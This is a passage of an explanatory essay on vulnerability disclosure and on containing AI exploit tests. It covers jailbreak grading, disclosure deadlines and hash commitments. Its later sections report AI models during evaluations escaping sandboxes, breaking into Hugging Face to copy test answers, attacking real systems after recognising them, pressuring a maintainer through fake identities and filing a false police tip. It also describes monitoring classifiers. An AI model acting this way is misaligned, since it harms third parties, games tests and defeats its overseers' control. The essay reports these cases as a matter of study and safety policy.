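Open-weight models make the choice of baseline matter even more. GLM-5.3 can build working Firefox exploits. If the baseline includes it, a jailbreak that got a similar exploit from Fable 5 would score close to zero now, but it might have scored high in June, before GLM-5.3 came out.

0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* differs from Anthropic's scale by treating a jailbreak as worse if it works more widely. 0DIN, a programme that rewards people for reporting flaws in AI models, gives a jailbreak up to 10 points, 4 of which depend on the share of vendors and models it affects. This approach suits deciding how many companies need to act, but Anthropic's is better suited to deciding whether one company should withdraw its model, because withdrawal achieves little if attackers can get the same help elsewhere.

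The choice of baseline largely determines the grade, and for now the company whose model failed often makes that choice. Barton-Cooper and Gleave support Anthropic's scale but argue that companies have a reason to understate the severity of jailbreaks. They want researchers to be able to appeal to an independent expert, and eventually want an outside organisation to do the grading. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers and might benefit from such a change, but the companies' conflict of interest is real. In June, for example, a rating of zero would have helped Anthropic argue for putting its product back on sale.

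CNAS, a Washington think tank, proposes that CAISI and the NSA reproduce each jailbreak and grade it. Unlike Anthropic's scale, its scale covers whether the technique works only in a single exchange or also over a long task that an agent carries out by itself. That would have been useful to know about Fable 5. But the NSA isn't a neutral judge either if, as the Post reported, it wanted controls on the model before anyone had reported the jailbreak.

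Government testing before release could provide better evidence for either grader. An executive order of 2 June set up a voluntary process for companies and the government to cooperate on releasing advanced models. As part of that work, Anthropic has promised officials early access to models that surpass existing ones in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards. Evaluators can then measure what a model can do and how much of that a jailbreak unlocks, which the comparison with eight weaker models could not show. Anthropic also promised to report significant jailbreaks to the government and let it test the fixes.

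It is doubtful that this process is still fully voluntary. Sources told Fox Business that the government had described Fable 5 as the order's first test case, and the compulsory letter came ten days after the order. One official told Axios that any model at the level of Mythos or above would have to go through the administration. According to Mayer Brown, another AI developer limited a new release to a small group of partners on 26 June at the government's request.

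The scale is still far from being an industry standard. In August, Barton-Cooper and Gleave were still urging other developers to join the work. Google had helped draft the scale, but Google DeepMind, like Meta and SpaceXAI, still excluded jailbreaks from its vulnerability reporting programme.

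## Disclosing the flaw and withholding the exploit

Safeguards and access tiers affect who can get a model to write an exploit. Once the exploit exists, whoever holds it must decide whether to give it to the software's maintainer and whether to publish it. An exploit kept on an isolated machine can hurt someone only if it leaks. Sending it to the maintainer puts a copy in a mailbox, and perhaps a bug tracker, that a thief could break into. Publishing it lets any attacker copy it, and nobody can recall those copies.

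Disclosing a flaw while withholding the exploit works only if whoever runs the model can keep the exploit secret. If a public chatbot writes an exploit for an anonymous user, that user, not the company, decides where the code goes next. A company's own researchers, or a verified security team, can write an exploit, learn how severe the flaw is and keep the code to themselves.

A finder can also choose how much to publish: a short warning, an explanation of the faulty code, an input that triggers the flaw or the finished exploit. Carlini and colleagues explained in prose, step by step, how Mythos Preview exploited some patched Linux flaws to gain administrator rights. An expert could rebuild much of an exploit from such an account, and could do it faster with a capable model.

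### How deadlines became the compromise

Security researchers have argued for decades about how much to publish. Full disclosure means releasing all the details, often with exploit code, as soon as the finder has them. The main argument for it is that a company can ignore a private report for years but has to respond to a public exploit. Publication also lets users protect themselves, for instance by switching off the affected feature. If attackers already know about the flaw, secrecy only stops the people they target from learning about it.

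The case for private reporting is that most users can't repair their own software, so until a patch exists, a public exploit helps attackers much more than it helps users. The exploit also gives people with little skill an attack they couldn't have written.

A disclosure deadline is a compromise in which the finder stays quiet at first but publishes the flaw on a set date, whether or not the company has finished its patch. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, made 90 days the best-known deadline. Google and Microsoft clashed in 2015 over how rigidly Google applied it, according to Tech Brew. From February of that year, Project Zero could grant companies a 14-day extension.

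Project Zero has changed its policy more than once on what should happen after a patch. According to ITPro's *Google's Project Zero trials 120 day disclosure window for new software flaws*, the team began publishing automatically at 90 days in January 2020, and Facebook's researchers were among those who followed. In 2021 Project Zero added a 30-day wait after a patch to give users time to install it. Willis (2021), who announced the change, described the policy as an attempt to balance the interests of users, software makers and other researchers.

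Companies mostly met the deadlines. By July 2025, Project Zero had counted 2,131 flaws with a 90-day deadline and published only 95 of them without a patch, according to a page it keeps updating (Project Zero, 2019). This is good evidence that large software makers can work to a deadline, but weaker evidence that volunteers can, since they may have no paid staff to assign to a repair.

It is harder to establish how much public exploit code speeds up attacks. ITPro describes hackers scanning for vulnerable F5 equipment shortly after technical details of several critical flaws appeared. The NGINX attacks followed a public exploit, but the attackers could also study the patch. Researchers also tend to publish exploits for flaws that attackers would want to use anyway. A fair test would compare similar flaws patched on the same day, with exploit code public for only half of them.

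Attackers sometimes act before an exploit or even a patched release is available. Anil Madhavapeddy helps maintain cohttp, a web library for the programming language OCaml. In August 2026 he posted a fix for a flaw that could let visitors reach files outside the intended folder. In *Just a rumour of a bug is enough*, Madhavapeddy (2026) reports that minutes later his own web server was receiving requests with the exact pattern of the bug. He also found that his AI agents could work out the exploit from a rough idea of the bug.

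This is only one case, and attackers routinely try that general type of attack on servers, but it suggests that keeping exploit code private protects people less than it used to, at least for simple flaws. A flaw like the NGINX overflow is different, because an attacker who knew about it still had to get past address randomisation.

### From candidate to patch

Anthropic has to decide which of its models' findings to send out at all. Its usual route begins with one of six outside security firms. The firm reproduces the problem, judges whether it is real and how severe, checks whether a fix already exists and writes a report for the maintainer. Anthropic also sends some findings directly, without this outside check, including when maintainers ask for them. Anthropic gives these totals for 2 November 2026:

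| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as valid | 6,009 |
| Reported after outside review | 1,862 |
| Reported directly | 3,225 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard*, a candidate can be any distinct crash or suspected flaw, so the first number is not a count of vulnerabilities. The "valid" category is also fairly broad, since it includes bugs that someone else had already reported and bugs that the maintainer is unlikely to fix, for example because they affect code that users can't normally reach.

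The backlog is growing. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), published on 8 October, lists over 29,000 candidates, of which about 6,000 had been reviewed. Less than four weeks later, there were roughly 9,000 more candidates but only a few hundred more reviews. At that pace, the firms would need several years to review the remaining 31,590 findings, even if the models found nothing new.

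The patch count is harder to interpret because it leaves out fixes that Anthropic hasn't noticed and many of the reports are recent. In May, Anthropic put the average time to patch a high- or critical-severity bug at two weeks, but that average can include only bugs that already have patches, and difficult bugs take longest to patch. By then, maintainers had patched 75 of 530 high- and critical-severity bugs.

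Companies fix their own code faster than open-source maintainers do. In the first three weeks of Claude Security, Anthropic's scanning product, customers used an older model to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. They didn't have to persuade a stranger that the bug was real or wait for a volunteer to have time to fix it. The open-source totals above don't include these patches.

Project Glasswing's partners found more than 100,000 vulnerabilities between April and July, according to BriefTea's *Anthropic expands AI program for security teams to find software flaws*, which summarises a Reuters report. At first, the partners had to keep their findings inside the programme. Tech Brew reports that some had requested this condition. Anthropic changed the terms in May, and partners can now share findings, tools and code with regulators, maintainers or the public, as long as they follow responsible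 disclosure (Quartz, 2026). This matters because several companies often build the same open-source component into their products, so a flaw that one partner finds could affect the others too.

### Proving a claim without revealing it

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, over 99% of the flaws the model had found had no patch. The company wanted credit for the findings but couldn't safely describe most of them, so Carlini and colleagues published hashes of some of the reports and exploits.

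A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of characters. The same file always gives the same string, and changing a single letter gives a completely different one. Anthropic used a standard function called SHA-3. If H is the function and d is the document, the commitment works like this:

1. The finder writes d and computes its hash, h = H(d).
2. The finder publishes h and keeps d private.
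3. Once it is safe to do so, the finder publishes d. Anyone can then compute H(d) and check that it equals h.

Nobody can feasibly work backwards from h to d, so an attacker can't use the hash to find the flaw. The finder also can't feasibly make two different documents with the same hash, so it can't replace a weak report with a better one later. The April hashes are 224 bits long, so finding two documents with the same hash by trial and error would take about 2<sup>112</sup> attempts, far more than any computer could make.

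Hashing protects a very short document less well. If the document contained only the name of a program, an attacker could hash the names of a few thousand programs and look for a match. A long technical report is practically impossible to guess, and adding a random string to a short file before hashing it prevents this attack.

The hash proves little more than that the finder had a particular file. Carlini and colleagues point out that the file could be empty. Until the finder publishes the file, outsiders can't tell whether the flaw is real or the exploit works. Even after publication, the hash doesn't show whether a model wrote the exploit without help.

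A finder could also publish 100 hashes, reveal the 60 most impressive documents and stay silent about the rest. Anthropic's public ledger, which had 7,349 entries in early November, makes this harder because the hash of a withdrawn entry stays on the page with a note that Anthropic withdrew it. The ledger's dates come from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day the hash first appeared, so an outsider needs an independent copy of the page to check them.

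Hashing an exploit also creates pressure to publish it. Carlini and colleagues promised to replace each hash in their post with the document it was computed from, no later than "90 plus 45 days" after reporting the flaw. Some of those documents, including two attacks on web browsers, are proofs of concept with no separate report, so Anthropic would have to release the attack itself to keep that promise. For several flaws that give an ordinary user administrator rights, Anthropic hashed the report and the exploit separately. A finder who wants to withhold an exploit permanently can also hash the two separately and promise to reveal only the report.

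Under the "90 plus 45" limit, a maintainer had up to 90 days to produce a patch, and users had up to 45 more to install it. If Anthropic had reported a flaw on 7 April and the maintainer had released the patch on the last permitted day, the details could have stayed private until 20 August.

Anthropic struggled to keep to the timetable. In June, VulnCheck counted ten findings that Anthropic had still not disclosed after the 90-day deadline, and another 168 were due in the next 30 days. In November, Anthropic acknowledged that some serious flaws remained undisclosed past their deadline, and gave the maintainers another 30 days. Waiting may well have protected users, but a deadline puts little pressure on anyone if missing it has no consequences.

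### What OpenAI and Google do differently

Under OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025), a security engineer reviews each finding, and the company sends it privately to the software's maker. The report typically explains the impact and includes steps to reproduce the flaw or a proof of concept, which could be a trigger input or a working exploit. OpenAI sets no fixed deadline and usually publishes only with the maker's consent. It may make exceptions, such as when attackers are already using the flaw or the maker doesn't respond.

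OpenAI's *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) introduced the policy as preparation for more capable AI systems. The policy's flexibility suits a difficult repair that takes four months. But a maker that answers politely and does nothing could delay publication for a long time, which deadlines were meant to prevent.

CVE-2026-15903 shows how the approach works when the maker cooperates. It was one of the two flaws GPT-5.6-Cyber found in Chrome's V8 engine, and Google fixed it after OpenAI reported it privately. In August, OpenAI publicly explained that V8 had skipped a safety check when converting certain values to whole numbers, which could let an attacker read or change memory belonging to other objects. The announcement included a diagram of the attack's stages but no exploit code.

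OpenAI wrote an attack on Chrome, told Google about the flaw, and published an explanation without the full code. This showed Google how far an attacker could get while giving attackers less help than the code would have. The explanation still helps them somewhat, because it identifies the mistake in any copy of Chrome that hasn't been updated. In the same announcement, OpenAI mentioned over 400 serious flaws in the kernel of a popular operating system and three critical ones in a popular database. It named neither product and gave no hashes that would let outsiders check the claim later.

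Google's Project Zero, by contrast, has made its disclosure deadlines stricter. In *Policy and Disclosure*, Silvanovich (2026) announced on 13 November that the team would publish each flaw a fixed number of days after reporting it, with no extra wait after a patch. Three days later, Anthropic announced shorter deadlines.

| | Anthropic, for reports from January 2027 | OpenAI | Project Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
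| Deadline | 30 days for high and critical severity, 45 for the rest | None | 90 days, falling to 60 in February 2027 and 30 in January 2028 |
| Wait after a patch | Usually 30 days before full technical details | Usually until the maker agrees | None beyond the deadline |
| Extra time | 14 days on request if a fix is progressing | Case by case | Rare exceptions |
| Flaw already under attack | 7 days, with a possible 7 more | May publish without consent | A separate Google policy applies |

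Project Zero's new rule rewards early patches by keeping the details private for longer afterward. If a company patches a flaw on day 10, the details now stay private until day 90, unless the company asks for earlier publication or someone else reveals them first. Under the old policy, they would have come out 30 days after the patch, on day 40. A company that patches on day 85 now gets only five days before publication, down from 30.

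Anthropic's new rules have the odder effect that details can come out sooner when a flaw is unpatched. If a maintainer patches a serious flaw on day 29, Anthropic will usually hold back the full technical details until day 59. If the maintainer misses the deadline and gets no extension, the company aims to share details on day 30, when users still have no patch. That gives maintainers a strong reason to finish on time, but puts users at greater risk when maintainers don't.

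VulnCheck complained in June that Anthropic's policy appeared to contradict itself. The updated policy, *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, is still confusing. It commits Anthropic to sharing details at the deadline or when a patch comes out, whichever is first, but also to waiting 30 days after a patch before sharing details. These commitments are consistent only if the earlier details are much less complete than the later ones.

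Since July 2025, Project Zero has also tried announcing that a report exists, by publishing the product's name and the deadline about a week after reporting a flaw. Willis (2025) explained that the team does this because a fix often goes from one company to another, such as from a chip maker to a phone maker, and protects nobody until it reaches the user's device. Schneier on Security's *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy* (2025) expressed "mixed feelings" about the idea.

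There is more reason for doubt now. An attacker learns much less from an announcement that gives only a product's name than from the rough description Madhavapeddy gave his agents, but still learns that a search is likely to succeed. Anthropic's ledger omits even the project's name until the disclosure period ends.

### The argument over shorter deadlines

Anyone who sets a long deadline assumes that nobody else will find the flaw in the meantime. Anthropic reports in *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) that different finders are coming across the same bugs more often as models improve.

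Suppose there is a 2% chance each month that someone else finds a given flaw. The chance that nobody else has found it after 90 days is 0.98<sup>3</sup>, or about 94%, so giving the maintainer three months adds little risk for users. If the monthly chance is 20%, that figure falls to 0.8<sup>3</sup>, or about 51%. Someone else is then about as likely as not to find the flaw before the deadline, and some of the people who find such flaws will be criminals.

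A shorter deadline helps only if it makes the patch arrive sooner. If a maintainer needs 60 days whatever the deadline, publishing on day 30 lets every attacker read about the flaw 30 days before the patch is ready. Without publication, there would be a fair chance that no attacker knew about the flaw during that time. If the threat of publication instead gets the patch out by day 30, users are clearly better off.

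The companies that receive Project Zero's reports raised this danger when the team consulted them, so the team will shorten its deadline in stages. They also worried that an aggressive deadline would lead makers to fix Project Zero's bugs before more severe ones reported by others, and that some makers might give up on a deadline they had no hope of meeting. These companies would rather have more time, but their concern about more severe bugs is still convincing, because a team with one free engineer can't fix two bugs at once.

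Silvanovich rejects setting deadlines by severity, because severity affects how much harm a flaw can do but not how likely attackers are to find it. This is a good argument for assuming that minor flaws won't stay secret, but a weaker one about maintainers' time, since they still have to choose what to repair first. Project Zero also limits its reports to flaws with a demonstrated and substantial effect on security, so its single deadline doesn't have to cover the many trivial findings that curl receives.

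Anthropic gives maintainers 45 days instead of 30 when a flaw is rated medium rather than high, and it generally defers to the maintainer when they disagree about severity. This gives exploits a new use as evidence of how severe a flaw is. A working exploit would make it harder for a maintainer to defend a rating that was set too low to gain time. It could equally show that the flaw is difficult to use and that the longer deadline is safe.

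The shorter deadlines will cover less than they seem to. They don't apply to AI findings that no human has reviewed, such as those from OSS Scanner. Zorz (2026) notes in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* that Anthropic hasn't said which deadline applies to those. Up to early November, 63% of the company's reports had gone to maintainers without outside review. Anthropic also expects to negotiate longer periods for critical infrastructure and for flaws in internet standards, where many organisations have to change their software together.

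### Fixes, faster updates and exploit libraries

Deadlines put pressure on maintainers but don't give them more time. Anthropic therefore tries to include a candidate patch with each report, labelled with its origin, and to agree on a manageable pace with a project before sending it many findings. A patch can save a lot of work, but someone still has to review it. One of the patches that OSS-Scanner sent to curl would have introduced the vulnerability it was supposed to remove.

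Money helps somewhat. In August, Anthropic announced a $35 million fund for organisations that patch open-source software or automate patching. But the grants are credits for using Claude, so they pay for more AI-written fixes and not directly for the people who have to check them.

Users also have to install the patches. Silvanovich considers it reasonable, though imperfect, to assume that attackers can exploit a flaw as soon as a patch appears, and the tests of Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3 on newly patched software support that assumption. On that view, a 30-day wait after a patch mostly gives users a false sense of secrecy. Anthropic still finds the wait worthwhile. Both positions make some sense, because the wait does little against an attacker who uses a good model to compare the old and new versions, but it may stop others from copying a published attack.

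Faster updates would help against both kinds of attacker. Carlini and colleagues want software makers to release security fixes outside their normal schedules, and users to switch on automatic updates where they can. But a rushed update can break something, and a hospital may fear a failed machine more than a possible attack. Silvanovich suggests that makers also prepare stopgaps, such as switching off the vulnerable part of a program. This protects users until a patch is ready, though they lose a feature in the meantime.

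Security teams that can't update immediately may want the exploit itself to test whether their alarms detect it. Anyday Security offers a library called ExploitTotal for this purpose. Anyone can look up whether AI has managed to exploit a patched flaw, but only defenders the company has verified can download the proof of concept.

This is a more careful way to share exploits than posting them online, and the flaws already have patches. But criminals could use the public list of flaws that AI can exploit to decide where to spend their own computing budget. One dishonest customer could also copy the downloads and pass them on, and the library would be an attractive target for thieves. A leak would do limited damage if Anyday is right that attackers can produce similar code for about $25 a flaw. But at that price, the library is also less valuable to a well-equipped security team, which could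 write the exploits itself under one of the access programmes for verified users.

A library of zero-day exploits would be much harder to justify. Customers would have no patch to install, and a leak could give attackers exploits they might not have been able to build themselves. For unpatched flaws, detection rules are safer to share than the code used to test the rules, although a precise rule can also reveal where the flaw is.

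### Where governments come in

Several AI companies may now find the same flaw in the same week and each send the maintainer a report. The US executive order of 2 June 2026 provides for a vulnerability clearinghouse, which could merge duplicate reports and warn all users of an affected component at once.

Its records would also be a list of unpatched holes in important software. Foreign spies would want to steal it, and American agencies that use exploits themselves might be tempted to delay a repair. Merging reports requires only the location and cause of each flaw, so the records could leave out working exploits. That would reduce the harm from a theft, but it would not remove the agencies' conflict of interest.

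On 25 June the Linux Foundation launched Akrites, a shared security response team for critical open-source projects, with about 20 founding members that include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. According to *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on disclosure rules, Akrites is meant to give these projects one standard process for handling reports. A small project might then not have to learn each AI company's separate policy and deadlines.

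Since 11 September 2026, the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report actively exploited vulnerabilities within 24 hours through a single EU platform. Few companies can write, test and release a patch in a day, so many of these reports will describe flaws that users can't yet fix. The authorities therefore have to guard the reports as carefully as details of any other zero-day.

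The 24-hour reporting duty applies to real attacks. If an AI model exploits a flaw on a researcher's own test machine, that alone doesn't require the manufacturer to report it, however convincing the demonstration is. The manufacturer learns that its customers are in danger, and the finder's disclosure policy determines how much time it has to act.

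## Keeping exploit tests within authorised systems

An exploit that stays on a researcher's own test machine harms nobody else. But an AI agent that has to prove a flaw is real may also act on systems whose owners never agreed to a test, even if the user is honest and has permission to attack the original target.

### A local copy or a live system

A company that runs its online shop on NGINX can check whether the overflow threatens it by installing the same version with the same settings on a disconnected computer, running the exploit there and resetting the machine after each crash. It can instead run the exploit against the shop itself.

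The local test shows whether an attacker could take over this version with these settings, but the copy may not match the real server, which may have a filter in front of it or a setting that nobody wrote down. The live test resolves that uncertainty, but a failed attempt could crash the shop while customers are paying, and a successful one could expose their data to the tester. The company can often check for a mismatch more safely by comparing the live server's version and settings with those of the copy.

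A live server also connects to other systems, such as a payment service that another company runs. An exploit can take a tester from the server into those systems, and the server's owner can't give permission to test systems that belong to someone else.

### A harmless change as proof

In July 2026, researchers at the security company Hacktron proved that they could get into OpenAI's internal code repositories. They say they did so without reading anything sensitive. *Hacking OpenAI* (rootxharsh, s1r1us and iamnoooob, 2026) describes how they took control of OpenAI's public help forum, then used a flaw in the company's sign-in system to enter several employees' ChatGPT accounts. Claude Opus 4.8 helped them find missing security fixes in the forum's image-processing software. The accounts gave them access to the repositories, and potentially to employees' email and Slack messages.

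As proof, the researchers used an employee's account to open a harmless pull request, which is a proposed change to the code. OpenAI could look it up in its own records instead of relying on a screenshot. The researchers then stopped testing, and OpenAI confirmed a fix the same day.

The pull request is good evidence that an outsider could act inside the repository with an employee's permissions. It doesn't show that they could have got a malicious change past OpenAI's reviewers and into a product. It also can't prove that the researchers read nothing, so OpenAI has to trust them or check its access logs.

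The testers had sent OpenAI a first report several hours before they made the pull request. After sending a first report, a tester can ask the company to check the rest of the attack path. This may take longer, but it avoids using a real employee's account.

OpenAI paid the team $6,500 for the flaw on its side but pointed out that its bug bounty rules explicitly excluded the forum, which another company, Discourse, hosts. OpenAI could not have given the researchers permission to attack Discourse's servers, however careful they were. An AI agent following the same path might not detect that it had moved from one owner's system to another's.

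Permission also matters legally. The main US anti-hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, covers intentional access to a computer without authorisation. A tester who reads no data does less harm and may be less likely to face a complaint, but that doesn't make the access authorised.

### The breach of Hugging Face

OpenAI's models went much further the same month, although nobody had asked them to attack a live system. OpenAI (2026) says it was running the exploit-writing test ExploitGym on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model. It had switched off the usual safeguards to see the models' full abilities and placed them in an isolated environment without direct internet access.

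The models got out of their test environment and searched for the answers to the test. They inferred that Hugging Face might have them and broke into its systems between 11 and 13 July. According to OpenAI's later technical report, the models ran code on production servers, gained access to some internal data and downloaded four private code repositories. This was also useless as a test result, because a copied answer doesn't show that a model can exploit the flaw.

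Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity only on 19 July, although it had received earlier warnings. On 27 June, a monitoring tool had flagged unusual activity from an ExploitGym run, but the on-call staff advised that the run could continue. OpenAI acknowledges that some early signs could have led to a faster response.

OpenAI has since made several changes:

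- It is restricting outgoing connections from its research computers to a short list of approved destinations.
- It runs high-risk code in stronger sandboxes, behind two independent layers of network controls.
- It has expanded automated monitoring of the models' reasoning and actions. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false, they are expected to pause the work.

OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. That may be true, but a monitor is easier to design when the incident's warning signs are already known. The company also accepted slower research while it fixed the weaknesses.

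The Record reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, saw no malicious intent by OpenAI, but that the breach is likely to raise questions about liability. Rankiteo's *Hugging Face and OpenAI*, a summary of news coverage, mentions possible consequences under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. A law about intentional access is harder to apply when an agent breaks in without anyone intending it to. The Hacktron researchers, by contrast, chose their targets themselves.

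### Other tests that reached real systems

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave its agents internet access for a hacking exercise in late July, in which they had to find protected data on a simulated network. In 10 of the 122 runs covered by AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took a total of 19 actions outside the exercise. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and used fake identities to pressure the maintainer, who refused the code. AISI found no resulting harm. It no longer allows internet access by default in such tests, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

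Anthropic searched its own records after OpenAI's disclosure. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had broken into three organisations' systems during tests in an outside partner's environment. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a mistake had left the connection open, and they mostly treated the real systems as part of the simulation. Claude Opus 4.7 continued its attack even after recognising that the target was real, while a newer research model stopped. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) adds a fourth case, which the first search had missed.

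In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described less serious cases from a wider range of work, in which Claude used a basic flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website or worked around restrictions on data. Some of the cases involved US government websites, and Anthropic says the effects were minimal. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that in one case a small model sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder, and that the tip was marked as spam. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company has cut live web access for its internal evaluations.

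### Precautions and their costs

The most basic precaution is to run the exploit in an offline container, which protects other people's systems if the agent strays outside the test or mistakes a real server for a simulated one. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) asks outside evaluators to do this by default, with a connection only to the model, and to verify the set-up before every evaluation. They should also let the model try to escape first, under close supervision.

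A defender can test an exploit against an offline copy of a single open-source library with little effort, because the agent mainly needs the program, its source code and a debugger. The defender does have to install any other tools in advance. AISI had left internet access on partly so that agents could download what they needed. A large system with many connected machines and services is harder to copy.

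Written limits are easier to set up. They tell the agent which systems it may attack and what it may do to them, which helps prevent honest misunderstandings. Anthropic recommends phrasing them as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims that the agent has no access. If such a claim is false, the agent may conclude that the real systems it finds are simulated.

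A list of forbidden actions can easily omit something. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the instructions in that case ruled out logging in, making purchases and entering personal data, but not submitting forms. It is safer to list the permitted targets and forbid everything else. OpenAI advises its approved users to enforce the limits with technical permissions, since an agent can ignore a written rule. But a narrow test can miss serious problems. Hacktron would not have discovered how much damage the forum flaw could do if it had tested only the forum.

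Anthropic also wants evaluators to confirm that each challenge has a solution, because agents often look for ways round an impossible task. A defender with a new flaw can't do this, because the defender is testing whether the flaw can be exploited. Even ExploitGym probably includes flaws that nobody can exploit. The instructions should therefore state that "I could not exploit this" is an acceptable answer. This probably won't be enough, because some of AISI's agents went out of bounds even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly.

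A further safeguard is to review each action before it runs. Anthropic has built a classifier that looks for attempts to escape a test or signs of unexpected internet access. When it finds either, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. This can stop an attack that a written rule failed to prevent, while reviewing the records afterwards can only reveal it. Ciaran Martin, who founded the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, said in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* that the summer's incidents had different causes but all involved a lack of monitoring.

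Reviewing every action takes time and computing power, and false alarms add up over a long task. If an agent takes 2,000 harmless actions and the reviewer wrongly blocks one in 10,000, about 18% of runs will end early. If the reviewer wrongly blocks one in 1,000, about 86% will. The reviewer also has to know the limits of the test, because an exploit looks like an attack even when it is aimed at the right target.

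Someone with authority over the target should also approve any live test in advance. That person can check who owns each system, make sure there are backups and choose a quiet hour. Waiting for approval causes delay, which matters most when attackers are already using the flaw. Approval also protects less if a busy manager receives 50 requests a day and accepts them all. To limit both problems, the agent could develop the exploit on an offline copy, then ask for permission to run the finished version once against the live system, with a harmless final step.

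### Is the problem exploit writing or network access?

The Hugging Face breach is the best evidence against exploit writing itself. OpenAI had tried to keep its models off the internet, but they got out using the same skills that ExploitGym measures. Anthropic says cybersecurity evaluations favour persistence and creativity in getting around obstacles. Writing good exploits requires both, so a model that gets better at it may also become harder to contain.

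The other incidents are mainly evidence against giving models network access. Anthropic's four break-ins happened because someone had left a connection open, and AISI had deliberately provided one. AISI says its agents didn't try to break out of their sandbox. Cutting off internet access would also have prevented the false police tip, whereas a ban on exploit writing would not have, because the model was doing sample tasks on randomly chosen web pages.

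Anthropic at first described its incidents as closer to a "harness and operational failure" (a problem with the test set-up) than a failure of the model's alignment. A month later it blamed both, saying the models had explained away signs that their targets were real and had been willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. Better-isolated test environments limit the damage from such behaviour but don't correct it.

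For most requests to prove a flaw, network access is the larger problem. It is also the easier one to fix, because a maintainer can test an exploit on a local copy without going online. OpenAI took a similar approach, and by August it was running ExploitGym again in hardened, isolated environments with strict monitoring. For the most capable models, though, an offline container reduces the risk but does not eliminate it.

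Anthropic says the safeguards on its public models would have blocked the actions in its July incidents. But a defender who needs an exploit has to use a model without those safeguards, such as Mythos 5. Approved users therefore need much the same containment as the companies' own testers, and Anthropic is preparing guidance for them.
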